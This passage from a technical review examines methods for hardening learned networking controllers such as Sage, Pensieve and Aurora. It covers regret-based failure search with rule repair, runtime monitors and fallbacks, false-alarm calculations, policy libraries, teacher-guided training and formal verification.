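It is also unclear how much of REGUARD's lead comes from searching for regret. Hè and colleagues describe the 2019 method of Gilad and colleagues as a search for conditions that degrade the controller. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes the same method as maximising the gap to the best possible result while penalising abrupt changes in bandwidth. If *GENET* is right, the earlier method also searched for regret, and REGUARD's larger gaps may partly reflect looser limits on the network conditions.

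### Three kinds of mistake

**Sage** slows down too much and recovers too slowly. In one scenario with high bandwidth and intermittent packet loss, it treated the losses as congestion, and its throughput was 94 percent lower than that of BBR, which stayed close to the link's capacity.

In another scenario, the bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 Mbps. Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to get back to half its earlier size. BBR also cut its window, but it was back to half after 50 milliseconds and reached 1,342 packets after 100. BBR's response isn't obviously right either, because a 5 Mbps link needs about three seconds to send that many packets, so a full window could create a very long queue if the bandwidth stayed low. Growing the window this fast helps BBR when bandwidth returns quickly and the score favours throughput.

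Pensieve selects bitrates that are too high when bandwidth is scarce. Over one set of decisions, it averaged 466 Kbps, compared with 304 Kbps for the reference. The gap was wider in the 21 percent of decisions where Pensieve selected a higher bitrate than the reference. In those, it averaged 1,073 Kbps, compared with 309 Kbps for the reference.

**Park** sends small jobs to slow servers. On normal workloads it sent 5.6 percent of jobs to Server 1, which has a speed of 0.2. In REGUARD's scenarios it sent 76.3 percent there, although at least one fast server was idle for 98 percent of the decisions. Server 9, which has a speed of 1.1, would finish the same job in less than a fifth of the time.

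Park's failure followed a workload change similar to the traffic changes that matter in datacenters. The workload had shifted to mostly small jobs, with a few bursts of large ones, and the servers had plenty of spare capacity. A test that only increased the load might have missed the mistake.

### Turning failed runs into rules

After finding high-regret scenarios, REGUARD compares the policy's decisions with those of the heuristic that did better. It marks a state as risky if the regret of the whole run exceeds a threshold and the heuristic does better from that state. Each example then gets one of three labels: back off, push harder, or leave the decision alone. Ambiguous cases get the last label.

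A rule-learning program called NetNomos looks for combinations of measurements that predict these labels. The thresholds in its rules are percentiles of what the policy observes under normal conditions. One rule for Sage is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(\text{rise in loss}\ge p_{95})\ \wedge\ (\text{minimum loss}\ge p_{95})\\
&\wedge\ (\text{RTT}\le p_{25})\ \wedge\ (\text{delivery rate}\le p_{10})\ \Rightarrow\ \text{push harder}
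\end{aligned}
$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and $p_{95}$ is the value that 95 percent of normal observations don't exceed. The rule applies when losses are unusually high and rising, but round trips are short and Sage is already sending little. Short round trips suggest that the queue is nearly empty, so congestion probably isn't causing the losses. REGUARD then raises Sage's rate adjustment by a small fixed step.

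For Pensieve and Park, the rules exclude some bitrates or servers, and REGUARD chooses whichever remaining option the policy ranks highest. In all three systems, the policy still makes every decision to which no rule applies, so this is a much smaller intervention than handing control to a fallback.

The Sage rule might be wrong in a datacenter. During an incast, a shallow switch buffer can overflow before the queue adds much delay. High loss, a low rate and a short round trip could then mean that hundreds of servers are sending at once, and sending faster would cause more losses. An operator would have to learn new rules from datacenter traffic, with incasts among the permitted conditions.

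The rules would also have to run faster. REGUARD adds 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds to each decision. Sage makes a decision only every 10 milliseconds, but the added delay is hundreds of times longer than a round trip in a modern RDMA network. Simple comparisons can run much faster. A network card evaluates RL-CC's decision trees, which are made of such comparisons, in 0.9 microseconds.

### How well the rules work

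Hè and colleagues report that the first set of rules removed 85.0 percent of the gap for Pensieve, 80.0 percent for Sage and 79.1 percent for Park, on scenarios they had not used to learn the rules. An earlier version of their paper gives the underlying values and those for three kinds of retraining. Lower values are better, and values are comparable only within a row.

| Controller and conditions | Original policy | With rules | Fine-tuned on one kind of scenario | Fine-tuned on all kinds | Retrained with Genet |
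|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, REGUARD's scenarios | 633 | 95 | 555 | 580 | 1,329 |
| Pensieve, normal | 0.565 | 0.459 | 0.590 | 0.604 | 0.702 |
| Sage, REGUARD's scenarios | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.201 | 0.141 | 0.155 |
| Sage, normal | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| Park, REGUARD's scenarios | 0.335 | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.135 | 0.287 |
| Park, normal | 0.0029 | 0.0023 | 0.0031 | 0.0041 | 0.0052 |

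Park's values imply a reduction of 73 percent, not 79. The rules did not harm average performance under normal conditions, where all three gaps shrank slightly. These averages could still include some normal runs in which a rule applied at the wrong time.

The rules also helped in scenarios from other search methods. For Sage, they reduced the gap on random scenarios from 0.167 to 0.007, which suggests that they correct a general weakness. But on scenarios from Gilad and colleagues' method, fine-tuning on all kinds of scenario worked better for Park, reducing its gap from 0.071 to 0.025, while the rules reduced it to 0.037.

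REGUARD can repeat the process by searching for failures of the corrected policy, adding them to its examples and learning new rules from all the examples. After three repetitions, the average gap it found had fallen from 63.8 to 3.8 percent for Sage and from 33.5 to 2.4 percent for Park. Pensieve's gap shrank by a factor of about 4,000 on the original scale. Most of the improvement came in the first two repetitions.

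These results are encouraging, but the limits of the guarantee apply here too. A new search found the remaining 3.8 percent in the corrected Sage, and a better search might find more. It would be useful to test the final rules with a different search method, given a large budget and the same permitted conditions.

### Why retraining did worse

Fine-tuning continues a trained policy's training on new examples. Hè and colleagues explain its side effects by noting that the same parameters affect the policy's behaviour everywhere, so a change that helps on a lossy link can alter decisions on an ordinary one. A rule that applies only under narrow conditions doesn't change those other decisions. Sage's results fit this explanation, since every form of retraining improved Sage on REGUARD's scenarios but made it much worse under normal conditions.

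But the comparison is biased towards the rules, which benefited from the heuristics' successful runs. Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage on recordings of its own runs in the difficult scenarios. Since Sage originally learned from recordings of handwritten controllers, they could naturally have fine-tuned it on BBR's successful runs as well. That experiment would have shown whether the rules did better because rules work better than retraining or because they drew on better examples.

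Another result suggests a problem with the procedure itself. Hè and colleagues say they tested each policy on the same kind of scenario it was fine-tuned on. If this includes the normal traces, Sage's gap rose from 0.009 to 0.078 after more training on normal conditions, so difficult scenarios can't have caused the increase.

Genet, a different retraining method, repeatedly looks for conditions in which the policy does worse than a chosen heuristic, then gives those conditions a 30 percent share of the training. Xia and colleagues reason that a policy can probably improve where a heuristic already does better, whereas a large gap to the best possible result may only mean that the conditions are hard. In their tests, Genet outperformed ordinary training by 8 to 25 percent for video streaming, 14 to 24 percent for congestion control and 15 percent for load balancing.

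One likely reason Genet did so badly in the REGUARD experiments is that it forgot how to handle the conditions it was first trained on. Xia and colleagues stopped after changing the training mix nine times, when they say the original conditions still made up about 10 percent of it, and they report only mild forgetting. Hè and colleagues ran Genet for 20 rounds. If each round gives 30 percent of the training to new conditions, the original ones end up with about 0.1 percent. Reserving a fixed share for the original conditions may not easily solve this, because Genet's performance got worse when Xia and colleagues tried it.

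Genet also has a different aim, which is to improve performance across a wide range of conditions. Xia and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee robustness against an adversary. In one of their tests on real Internet paths, a Genet-trained congestion controller did worse than the baselines because the path had a deeper queue than any in its training.

Retraining can work with fewer side effects, as Chen and colleagues found with Orca when they limited adversarial traces to 20 percent of the training mix. The share of ordinary conditions seems to matter a great deal, and Hè and colleagues' results don't rule out that a better mix would have worked.

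### Do REGUARD and CCLab disagree?

CCLab's results suggest that learned congestion controllers are more robust than handwritten ones, while REGUARD found a learned controller losing almost two thirds of its achievable score. Both findings can be true because the studies tested different controllers under different conditions and judged them by different standards.

CCLab tested Orca and Canopy, and REGUARD tested Sage. Because CUBIC keeps running inside Orca, a bad decision by Orca's neural network may not last long. Sage's slow recovery may therefore be a weakness of Sage rather than of learned control in general.

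CCLab's hostile traces varied only bandwidth, up to 96 Mbps, while REGUARD could also vary packet loss and delay. CCLab's adversaries therefore couldn't have produced the scenario with packet loss in which Sage's throughput dropped by 94 percent, or the fall from 150 to 5 Mbps.

The two studies differ most in their standard of comparison. Chen and colleagues compared each controller's utilisation on hostile traces with its own utilisation on random ones, while Hè and colleagues compared Sage with the best of three heuristics in the same scenario. No single heuristic could match the best of the three in every scenario. If BBR does best in one scenario and CUBIC in another, each has regret in the scenario where the other does better.

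Hè and colleagues didn't run their search against BBR or CUBIC, so their results can't show that Sage has worse hidden failures than handwritten controllers. AdvNet's searches found many such failures in handwritten ones. To settle the question, someone could run REGUARD's search against each of Sage, Orca, Canopy, BBR and CUBIC, with the same permitted conditions and search budget, using the best of the other four as the reference.

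## Detecting unfamiliar traffic and changing policy

The rules that Hè and colleagues derive with REGUARD correct a policy only in conditions similar to failures that a search has already found. For traffic that nobody anticipated, an operator could instead monitor the policy while it runs and hand control to a fallback when its decisions look unreliable. Other designs switch between several trained policies, or use a heuristic during training so that the policy makes fewer bad decisions later.

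In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied the monitoring approach by adding monitors to Pensieve, the learned bitrate controller. Their fallback, Buffer-Based, is a heuristic that picks the bitrate based on how much downloaded video is waiting to play.

### Three measures of doubt

Novelty detection checks whether the policy's inputs resemble its training data. After each chunk of video, the monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements. It passes the latest 5 of these pairs for real network traces, or the latest 30 for synthetic ones, to a one-class support vector machine. This program learns a boundary around most of the training data and classifies anything outside it as unfamiliar.

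Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to bad decisions, so Rotman and colleagues also tried measuring uncertainty in the outputs. An agent ensemble consists of five policies that train on the same data but start from different random parameters. If they choose differently, the training data probably didn't settle what to do. The monitor drops the two policies furthest from the average and measures how much the other three disagree:

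$$U_\pi=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

Here $\pi_i(a)$ is the probability that policy $i$ chooses bitrate $a$, and $\bar\pi$ is the average of the three policies. With two possible bitrates, the score is 0 if all three policies choose the higher one with probability 90 percent, and 0.74 if their probabilities are 90, 50 and 10 percent.

A value ensemble has one policy and five neural networks, each of which estimates the return the policy will earn from the current state. The monitor again drops two outliers, then adds up the distances of the remaining three estimates from their average. If those estimates are 20, 21 and 22, the sum is 2, and if they are 5, 20 and 35, it is 30.

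The novelty detector trained in under eight seconds, while each extra policy took about eight hours to train and each value network about four. Novelty detection added 0.5 ms to each decision, the agent ensemble 3 ms and the value ensemble 4 ms. These delays hardly matter for video, where decisions are seconds apart, but even the shortest is about 82 round trips between racks on ACC's testbed.

### Setting the thresholds

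A monitor that is too sensitive switches away from the learned policy on familiar traffic and loses its advantage there, while one that is not sensitive enough leaves a failing policy in control. The novelty detector switches policy only after three flags in a row, so that a single odd measurement doesn't trigger a change. The ensembles raise a flag when the variance of their disagreement score over the last five decisions exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, and switch after $l$ flags in a row.

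Rotman and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $l$ so that both ensembles performed as well as novelty detection on familiar data. Differences on unfamiliar data should then come from the choice of signal, not from one monitor being more cautious than another.

The monitor raises no flag when the policies disagree strongly but by the same amount at every step, because the variance is then zero. A limit on the disagreement score itself would catch this.

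### Results on video streaming

The experiments used recordings from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, plus four synthetic datasets in which each throughput value is an independent random draw. Training on each dataset and testing on all six gives 6 matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

On matched data, Pensieve always beat Buffer-Based. The monitored versions performed between the two because they sometimes switched to Buffer-Based unnecessarily. On mismatched data, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three monitors improved Pensieve's mean, median and worst results there.

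Novelty detection had the best mean and the best worst case, while the value ensemble had the best single result. The agent ensemble had a slightly better median than either, but its mean was worse than random choice, so it must have failed badly on some pairs. Rotman and colleagues suspect that its policies had learned different but equally good strategies. The policies would then disagree even on familiar data, and calibrating the monitor to that disagreement would make it too tolerant. In the slides for their talk, *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems* (2020), the researchers explain that value estimates avoid this problem because two good strategies can have similar values even when their actions differ.

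Of the 30 mismatched pairs, 28 involve at least one synthetic dataset, so the results provide little evidence about moving from one real network to another. Each test also used a single dataset throughout, so none measured how quickly a monitor detects a change partway through. The researchers describe no rule for returning control to Pensieve after a handover.

### RL-ADR: a library of policies

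A single fallback discards everything the policy has learned. *Scalable Dynamic Resource Allocation via Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents RL-ADR, a method that instead trains a library of policies and chooses among them at every step.

RL-ADR controls processor frequency, not network bandwidth. The processor is in a server that runs the user plane function, the software that forwards users' packets in a 5G network. RL-ADR sets one frequency for the cores, between 800 and 2,300 MHz, and another for the uncore (shared parts such as the cache), between 800 and 2,400 MHz. The server drops packets if the frequencies are too low and wastes power if they are too high.

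RL-ADR trains using domain randomisation, which varies the training conditions at random in the hope that real conditions will resemble some of them. It divides the range of packet rates into five intervals and generates a short flat, rising or falling trace for each of the 25 combinations of starting and ending interval. It trains a single policy on these traces in turn, and after each one it stores a copy of the policy labelled with that trace's start and end rates.

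In use, RL-ADR looks for policies trained on a trace that covered the current rate and moved in the same direction. If several qualify, it picks the one with the narrowest range. Suppose the rate rises from 3.0 to 3.4 million packets per second, and the library has one policy trained on a rise from 1.2 to 6.5 million and another trained on a rise from 2.9 to 3.8 million. Both qualify, and RL-ADR uses the second.

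RL-ADR limits the damage from a bad choice with a safe data buffer, a table drawn from the training data that lists suitable frequencies for particular packet rates. It never goes below the frequencies listed for the nearest lower rate. If no policy qualifies, it uses the frequencies listed for the nearest higher rate. Above 5 million packets per second, where drops are more likely, the table lists higher frequencies, which reduces the power savings.

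After training on 25 synthetic traces spanning 18 seconds, RL-ADR dropped no packets on two unseen three-hour traces. It used at least 14.5 percent less power than static allocation and performed comparably to an oracle. Each training trace probably lasted 18 seconds, for a total of 7.5 minutes, because the reward counts packet drops over a full second and 18 seconds split among 25 traces would leave less than a second each.

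Static allocation is a weak baseline because one fixed setting has to handle the busiest moment. The safe data buffer adapts to the packet rate without a neural network, so the 14.5 percent doesn't show how much the learned policies contribute. Wang and colleagues also assume that RL-ADR can observe the true packet rate. If packets arrived at a familiar rate but suddenly needed more processing, RL-ADR would select a policy as usual, but that policy also receives eight processor measurements, which might reveal the change.

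Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, tested a similar library on traces from a production web cluster. Their simulated proxy decides how long to wait before sending a copy of a slow request to a second server. They trained one policy per type of workload and chose among them based on the arrival rate and size of jobs. The system did just as well when the selector was wrong 10 percent of the time. A general-purpose change detector worked poorly, because one workload changed too smoothly for it and another too often.

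### A teacher during training

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Robust DRL-Driven Networking Systems via Teacher-Student Learning*, use a heuristic as a teacher that advises the policy in critical states. The advice stops when training ends, so the deployed policy needs no monitor and loses no time switching policies. However, nothing protects it in conditions missing from its training.

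The teacher is supposed to correct two kinds of mistake. Wrong decisions lower average performance. For example, a load balancer might put a short job behind several long ones. Risky decisions can raise the average but make results less consistent. A load balancer might queue a long job on a busy server and keep another server idle, which helps only if short jobs arrive soon.

A confidence check decides when to use the teacher's advice. Both of these conditions must hold:

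$$f(s)<T \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(s,a')>R(s,a)$$

$f(s)$ measures confidence in state $s$, with threshold $T$. $R$ is the cumulative reward after either the teacher's action $a'$ or the policy's own action $a$. For Pensieve, $f$ is the quality score of the last video chunk and $T$ is −20, which implies a long pause in playback. Comparing the two actions requires going back to the same state and trying both, which is possible in a simulator but not on a live network.

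When both conditions hold, training makes the teacher's action more likely, and the increase is larger when the gain in reward is larger. Zheng and colleagues also tried penalising Pensieve in critical states without suggesting a better action. This left Pensieve's worst results about the same on most datasets and made them worse on one.

Tail performance in 300 video sessions on synthetic traces improved with a buffer-based heuristic as the teacher, by 7.6 percent at the 90th percentile, 8.8 percent at the 95th and 10.7 percent at the 99th. Average performance stayed about the same. The 10.7 percent figure is uncertain because only about three sessions lie beyond the 99th percentile. The method brought no clear gain on high-bandwidth broadband traces, where Pensieve could already keep plenty of video buffered.

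Before the extra training, DeepLB, the load balancer in these experiments, did worse than its teacher on 42 percent of job sequences. In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues report that the training reduced the standard deviation of DeepLB's results by 37 percent, but in their results section they give this as the reduction in variance. If it was the variance, the standard deviation fell by only about 21 percent. For congestion control, with BBR as the teacher, Aurora took 0.7 seconds instead of 1.5 to reach the best sending rate on a simulated 20 Mbps link.

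### Detection delay and false alarms

A video player can afford to wait for several flags, but a datacenter switch has much less time. Suppose a monitor takes a sample every 500 µs and hands over control after three flags in a row. On familiar traffic, each sample has a 1 percent chance of a flag. If the samples are independent, the average number of samples until a false alarm is

$$N=\frac{1-p^{\,l}}{p^{\,l}\,(1-p)}$$

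where $p$ is the chance of a flag and $l$ is the number of flags in a row. For $p$ = 0.01 and $l$ = 3, this is 1,010,100 samples, or about 505 seconds.

| Flags in a row | Minimum detection time | Round trips of 6.13 µs | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ms | 82 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 1.0 ms | 163 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.5 ms | 245 | 505 seconds |
| 4 | 2.0 ms | 326 | 14 hours |

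Each additional flag makes false alarms about 100 times rarer and adds 500 µs to the detection time. If senders exceed the capacity of a 25 Gbps link by 10 percent for 1.5 ms, 469 KB of packets pile up and add 150 µs of delay. A larger overload could trigger priority flow control before the monitor finishes.

Detection takes longer if the detector doesn't flag every sample of unfamiliar traffic. If each sample has a 50 percent chance of being flagged, the same formula gives an average of 14 samples, or 7 ms. At 30 percent, the average is about 26 ms.

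If each switch raises one false alarm every 505 seconds, a network of 1,000 switches raises one about every half second. If the fallback runs for one second after each alarm, each switch spends only 0.2 percent of its time off the learned policy. But without a rule for returning control, the fallback would permanently replace the learned policy on a switch after about eight minutes on average.

### When samples are correlated

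These figures are too optimistic, because unusual traffic tends to last for more than one sample. Hamadanian and colleagues found strong correlation over time in their production traces. Most bursts within a rack are far shorter than 500 µs, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude in *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts* (2017) that the congestion events seen in coarser measurements are probably clusters of such bursts. A cluster that spans several 500 µs samples could cause a flag in each.

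Let $r$ be the chance that a flagged sample is followed by another, while the overall share of flagged samples stays at 1 percent. If each sample depends only on the one before it, the average wait for three flags in a row, starting from an unflagged sample, is

$$N=\frac{1}{r^2}\left(\frac{99}{1-r}+1+r\right)$$

When $r$ is 0.01, the samples are independent and the average time to a false alarm is again 505 seconds. The average falls to 5.6 seconds at $r$ = 0.1. At $r$ = 0.5, it is 0.4 seconds, more than 1,000 times sooner than with independent samples.

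The monitor's own design can add correlation between consecutive flags. On real traces, Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector uses five pairs of statistics, each calculated from ten measurements. A single odd measurement therefore stays in the input for 14 decisions, so requiring three flags in a row offers little protection against it.

An operator could space the samples further apart, but this would slow detection. The operator could also set the threshold by counting runs of flags in recorded traffic, though this accounts only for patterns in the recording.

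Some newer tests accumulate evidence instead of counting flags. *OpenTwin* (2026) describes one for checking whether a simulated copy of a mobile network still matches the real one. An evidence score starts at 1, and each measurement multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the measurement fits a change better than no change. The alarm sounds when the score reaches $1/\alpha$. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most $\alpha$, no matter how often the operator checks the score. After a change, the average delay in samples is at most

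$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+c}{I}$$

where $I$ is a lower bound on the average evidence per sample and $c$ collects the remaining constants. Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from 4.6 to 9.2. At $I$ = 0.5, this adds about nine samples to the bound, or 4.6 ms with samples every 500 µs.

Correlation between measurements is still a problem for this test. The test has to model it because the false-alarm guarantee requires each factor to average at most 1 given all earlier measurements. The delay bound also assumes that measurements after the change are independent. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) offers a similar false-alarm guarantee for learned controllers in general, but the guarantee applies to each period of operation separately. An operator who restarts such a monitor every minute with $\alpha$ at 1 percent could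 still get a false alarm every 100 minutes on average.

### Monitors for datacenters

There appears to be no published test of such a monitor on a datacenter network, even from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025), proposes guardrails for operating systems. A guardrail checks a stated property and takes a predefined action when that property does not hold. The action can be to log the problem, switch to a fallback, retrain the model or give some tasks lower priority.

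Their example protects LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly to a request, so the system can send the request to another drive. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often the model has mistakenly sent requests to a slow drive. If the rate exceeds 5 percent, the guardrail turns the model off. In their test, average latency fell afterward. This approach ignores unfamiliar inputs that do no harm, but it can't act until some harm has occurred.

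Telecom networks have a similar gap. The survey *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes runtime assurance as a missing layer and warns that the checks take up part of the time available for each decision. A datacenter switch would need a very simple check. It could compare a queue's length with a fixed limit, since switches already do this to mark packets.

### When the fallback fails

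Switching to a fallback helps only if the fallback performs better in the new conditions, and engineers tuned it for past conditions too. Zheng and colleagues note that the buffer-based video heuristic needs careful tuning. For datacenters, Zhang, Bai and Chen show in *Enabling ECN for Datacenter Networks with RTT Variations* that marking thresholds based on one fixed round-trip time can cause persistent queues if they are too high or reduce throughput if they are too low.

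*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), a study of mobile networks, proposes falling back to the action that has produced the best result so far. That action may have done well only because conditions were easy at the time.

A fallback can also be too weak or start too late. Analyzing mobile networks in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) argues that a fallback can't undo what the learned policy did unless it has more control over the system than the policy has. The network may also be beyond recovery when the fallback takes over, even if it is still within acceptable limits. For example, a switch's buffer might be so full that it overflows before senders can slow down. Al-Eryani adds that reducing false alarms uses up the same safety margin as a slow response.

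Control may also swing back and forth between the policy and the fallback. For example, if a monitor switches to the fallback when queues are unusually long, the fallback shortens them and the inputs look familiar again. The monitor then returns control to the policy, which lets the queues grow. Hamadanian and colleagues slowed this cycle with two thresholds. Their safeguard takes over when any server's queue passes 50 requests and returns control only when every queue is below 3. The cycle can still repeat if the policy keeps making the same mistake. Basing the decision to return control on arrival rates and flow sizes would help, since these depend less on which controller is running.

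Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Saxena and colleagues warn that fixing one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between the two. RL-ADR could similarly switch back and forth between policies when the packet rate is noisy, because each small rise or fall may trigger a change.

Anyone who can influence a monitor's measurements may be able to trigger the fallback. The damage depends on how much worse the fallback performs than the policy. In the storage service that Yan and colleagues studied, ACC achieved up to 20 percent more operations per second than fixed marking settings that they describe as well tuned, so forcing a switch back to such settings would reduce operations per second by at most about a sixth. Automatic retraining may be a more serious target, and Saxena and colleagues recommend protecting it against programs that deliberately trigger it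 over and over.

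## Proving properties of a learned controller

Formal verification can rule out some failures before a policy is deployed. It proves that a neural network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated range, which contains far more inputs than anyone could test one by one. For example, a proof might establish that a policy never raises its sending rate when its last three delay measurements are all high. By contrast, monitors check a policy while it runs, and searches such as REGUARD's can find failures but can't prove that none exist.

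### From a neural network to constraints

Many networking policies alternate between linear layers and ReLU (rectified linear unit) layers. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero, so an incoming value $z$ becomes $h=\max(0,z)$.

A verifier treats each weighted sum as an equation and each ReLU as a choice between two cases:

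$$(z\ge 0 \,\wedge\, h=z)\ \vee\ (z\le 0 \,\wedge\, h=0)$$

where $\vee$ means "or". It adds the permitted input range and the opposite of the desired condition, then looks for values that satisfy everything at once. Any it finds are a counterexample, an input for which the policy misbehaves. If it proves that no such values exist, the condition holds throughout the range.

A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of cases, so a version of Aurora with 48 ReLUs has up to about 280 trillion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at a time, but they still can't verify large neural networks. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir, Schapira and Katz chose networking policies partly because they are fairly small and each input has a clear meaning.

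### Bounds for two neurons

Take an invented policy with one input $d$, the queueing delay on a scale from 0 to 1, and two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,d),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2d-0.5),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

A positive $y$ raises the sending rate. The operator wants a proof that $y$ is never positive when $d$ is between 0.8 and 1.

Interval bound propagation starts from the input range and bounds each layer's outputs in turn. Here $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1, and $h_2$ lies between 1.1 and 1.5. The output is therefore at most 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which proves the property.

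If the range starts at 0.7 instead, the lower limit of $h_2$ drops to 0.9, and the upper bound on $y$ becomes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. This bound doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because it combines the value of $h_1$ at $d=1$ with the value of $h_2$ at $d=0.7$, and no single input produces both. Splitting the range at 0.85 gives upper bounds of −0.05 and −0.2 for the two halves, which together prove the property.

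An exact solver doesn't need the split. Neither ReLU changes its input in this range, so $y=d-(2d-0.5)=0.5-d$, which is at most −0.2. If the range started at 0.4, the solver would find a real counterexample at $d=0.4$, where $y=0.1$.

### Behaviour over several decisions

A controller's decision affects its next input, so some properties concern a sequence of decisions. Amir, Schapira and Katz's tool, whiRL 2.0, handles $k$ steps by making $k$ copies of the neural network and linking their inputs. Aurora's input covers the last ten measurement intervals, so consecutive inputs must agree on nine of them.

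To prove that a policy eventually does something good, whiRL 2.0 looks for $k$ consecutive states without a good decision:

$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_k:\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\neg G(x_i)$$

$T(x_i,x_{i+1})$ means that state $x_{i+1}$ can follow state $x_i$, and $G$ marks a good decision. In $k$-induction, the tool looks for a sequence of $k$ steps, starting from any state, that contains no good decision. If none exists, every run, however long, must contain a good decision at least once every $k$ steps. If one does exist, it might start in a state that the real system never reaches, so the tool tries a larger $k$.

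Amir and colleagues proved two properties of Aurora this way. The first is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if delay stays near its minimum and no packets are lost. This proof needed $k=2$ and took a few seconds. The second is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if the sender transmits packets at least twice as fast as they arrive but delay stays low. This proof needed $k=5$ and took about 4.5 hours.

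The second property is relevant to datacenters because shallow switch buffers can cause heavy loss with little delay. But the guarantee is weak, since a policy could raise its rate in four decisions out of five, lower it slightly in the fifth, and still satisfy the property.

A formal property can also be narrower than its description. Amir and colleagues proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve reduces video resolution on a poor connection. But their formula requires only that Pensieve rank some lower bitrate above the highest one. It also sets the last eight download times equal, so the proof doesn't cover a connection whose speed is changing.

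For DeepRM, the job scheduler, they proved that when five identical jobs are waiting, the policy always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if the cluster is full. This is odd, but it may do little harm, because in Mao and colleagues' original simulator, trying to start a job that doesn't fit has the same effect as waiting.

### Choosing policies that agree

Verification can also help an operator choose among several trained policies. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. Policies trained on the same data from different random starting points all learn to handle that data. On unfamiliar inputs, the data may not determine their decisions, so the policies may differ by chance. If they still agree, they have probably learned something that applies beyond the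 training data.

For policies $N_i$ and $N_j$ and a range of inputs $\Psi$, the verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs:

$$D_{ij}=\max_{x\in\Psi}\,\bigl|N_i(x)-N_j(x)\bigr|$$

It does this by binary search, repeatedly checking whether any input produces a difference of at least some amount. Each policy's disagreement score is its average $D_{ij}$ with the others. Suppose A and B differ by at most 2, A and C by 9, and B and C by 8. The scores are 5.5, 5 and 8.5, so C is removed first. In the main experiments, each round removed the 25 percent of policies with the highest scores, then recalculated the scores for the rest.

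Amir and colleagues tested this on 16 Aurora policies that had all done well in training, where the initial sending rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new conditions, the buffer was shallow and the initial rate was 2 to 8 times capacity, and only 7 of the 16 policies coped. The method removed all 9 that failed and kept the best policy. This comparison finishes before deployment and covers every input in the range, whereas Rotman and colleagues' ensembles measure disagreement while a policy runs.

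Agreement between policies is misleading when they share a mistake. If they all trained in a simulator without incasts, they might all respond to an incast in the same wrong way. Good policies can also disagree, and Rotman and colleagues suspected that theirs did. A single input that never occurs in practice can also raise a policy's score.

An experiment with Mountain Car, a standard control task, shows how much the method depends on the starting set of policies. Amir and colleagues had 12 policies that performed well under new conditions and 4 that didn't, and reran the method on subsets with fewer good policies. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen policy is good.

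| Good policies | Bad policies | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 74% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 54% |

Filtering always helped, but with mostly bad policies to choose from, the final choice was little better than a coin toss.

The case for using a verifier here is also mixed. Amir and colleagues tried replacing it with gradient search, which follows the slope of the difference between two policies and can miss the maximum. For the 16 Aurora policies, the simplest version of this search underestimated the disagreement in 50 of 120 pairs, but filtering still succeeded with two of the three removal rules, including the 25 percent rule. For a second set of Aurora policies, trained in longer episodes, it succeeded with all three. Overall, they report that gradient search kept bad policies in most cases, so verification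 seems to matter more on the other tasks.

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to neural networks that learn arithmetic. Arithmetic is a useful test because the right answer is known for any input.

### Properties over whole input ranges

Much earlier verification of networking policies started from one concrete input and checked small changes around it. Someone had to choose those inputs, and everything between them remained unchecked. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead compare two copies of a policy $\pi$ over a whole range $X$:

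$$\forall x\in X,\ \ l\le s\le u:\quad f\bigl(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)\bigr)\le d$$

The second copy's input differs from the first copy's by $s$, $f$ compares the two actions, and $d$ is a tolerance. A robustness property lets every measurement change slightly and limits how much the action can change. A monotonicity property changes one measurement in one direction and checks that the action doesn't change in the wrong direction.

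When a policy chooses from a list of actions, the tool diffRL separately checks each forbidden change from one action to another. For Pensieve, one check is whether a small rise in throughput can ever move the choice from the highest bitrate to the lowest. Each monotonicity property for Pensieve forbids six such changes, all drops of at least three bitrate levels, so a policy that dropped two levels when the connection improved would pass.

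Three solvers each had 600 seconds per question. The changes in measurements were at most 0.01.

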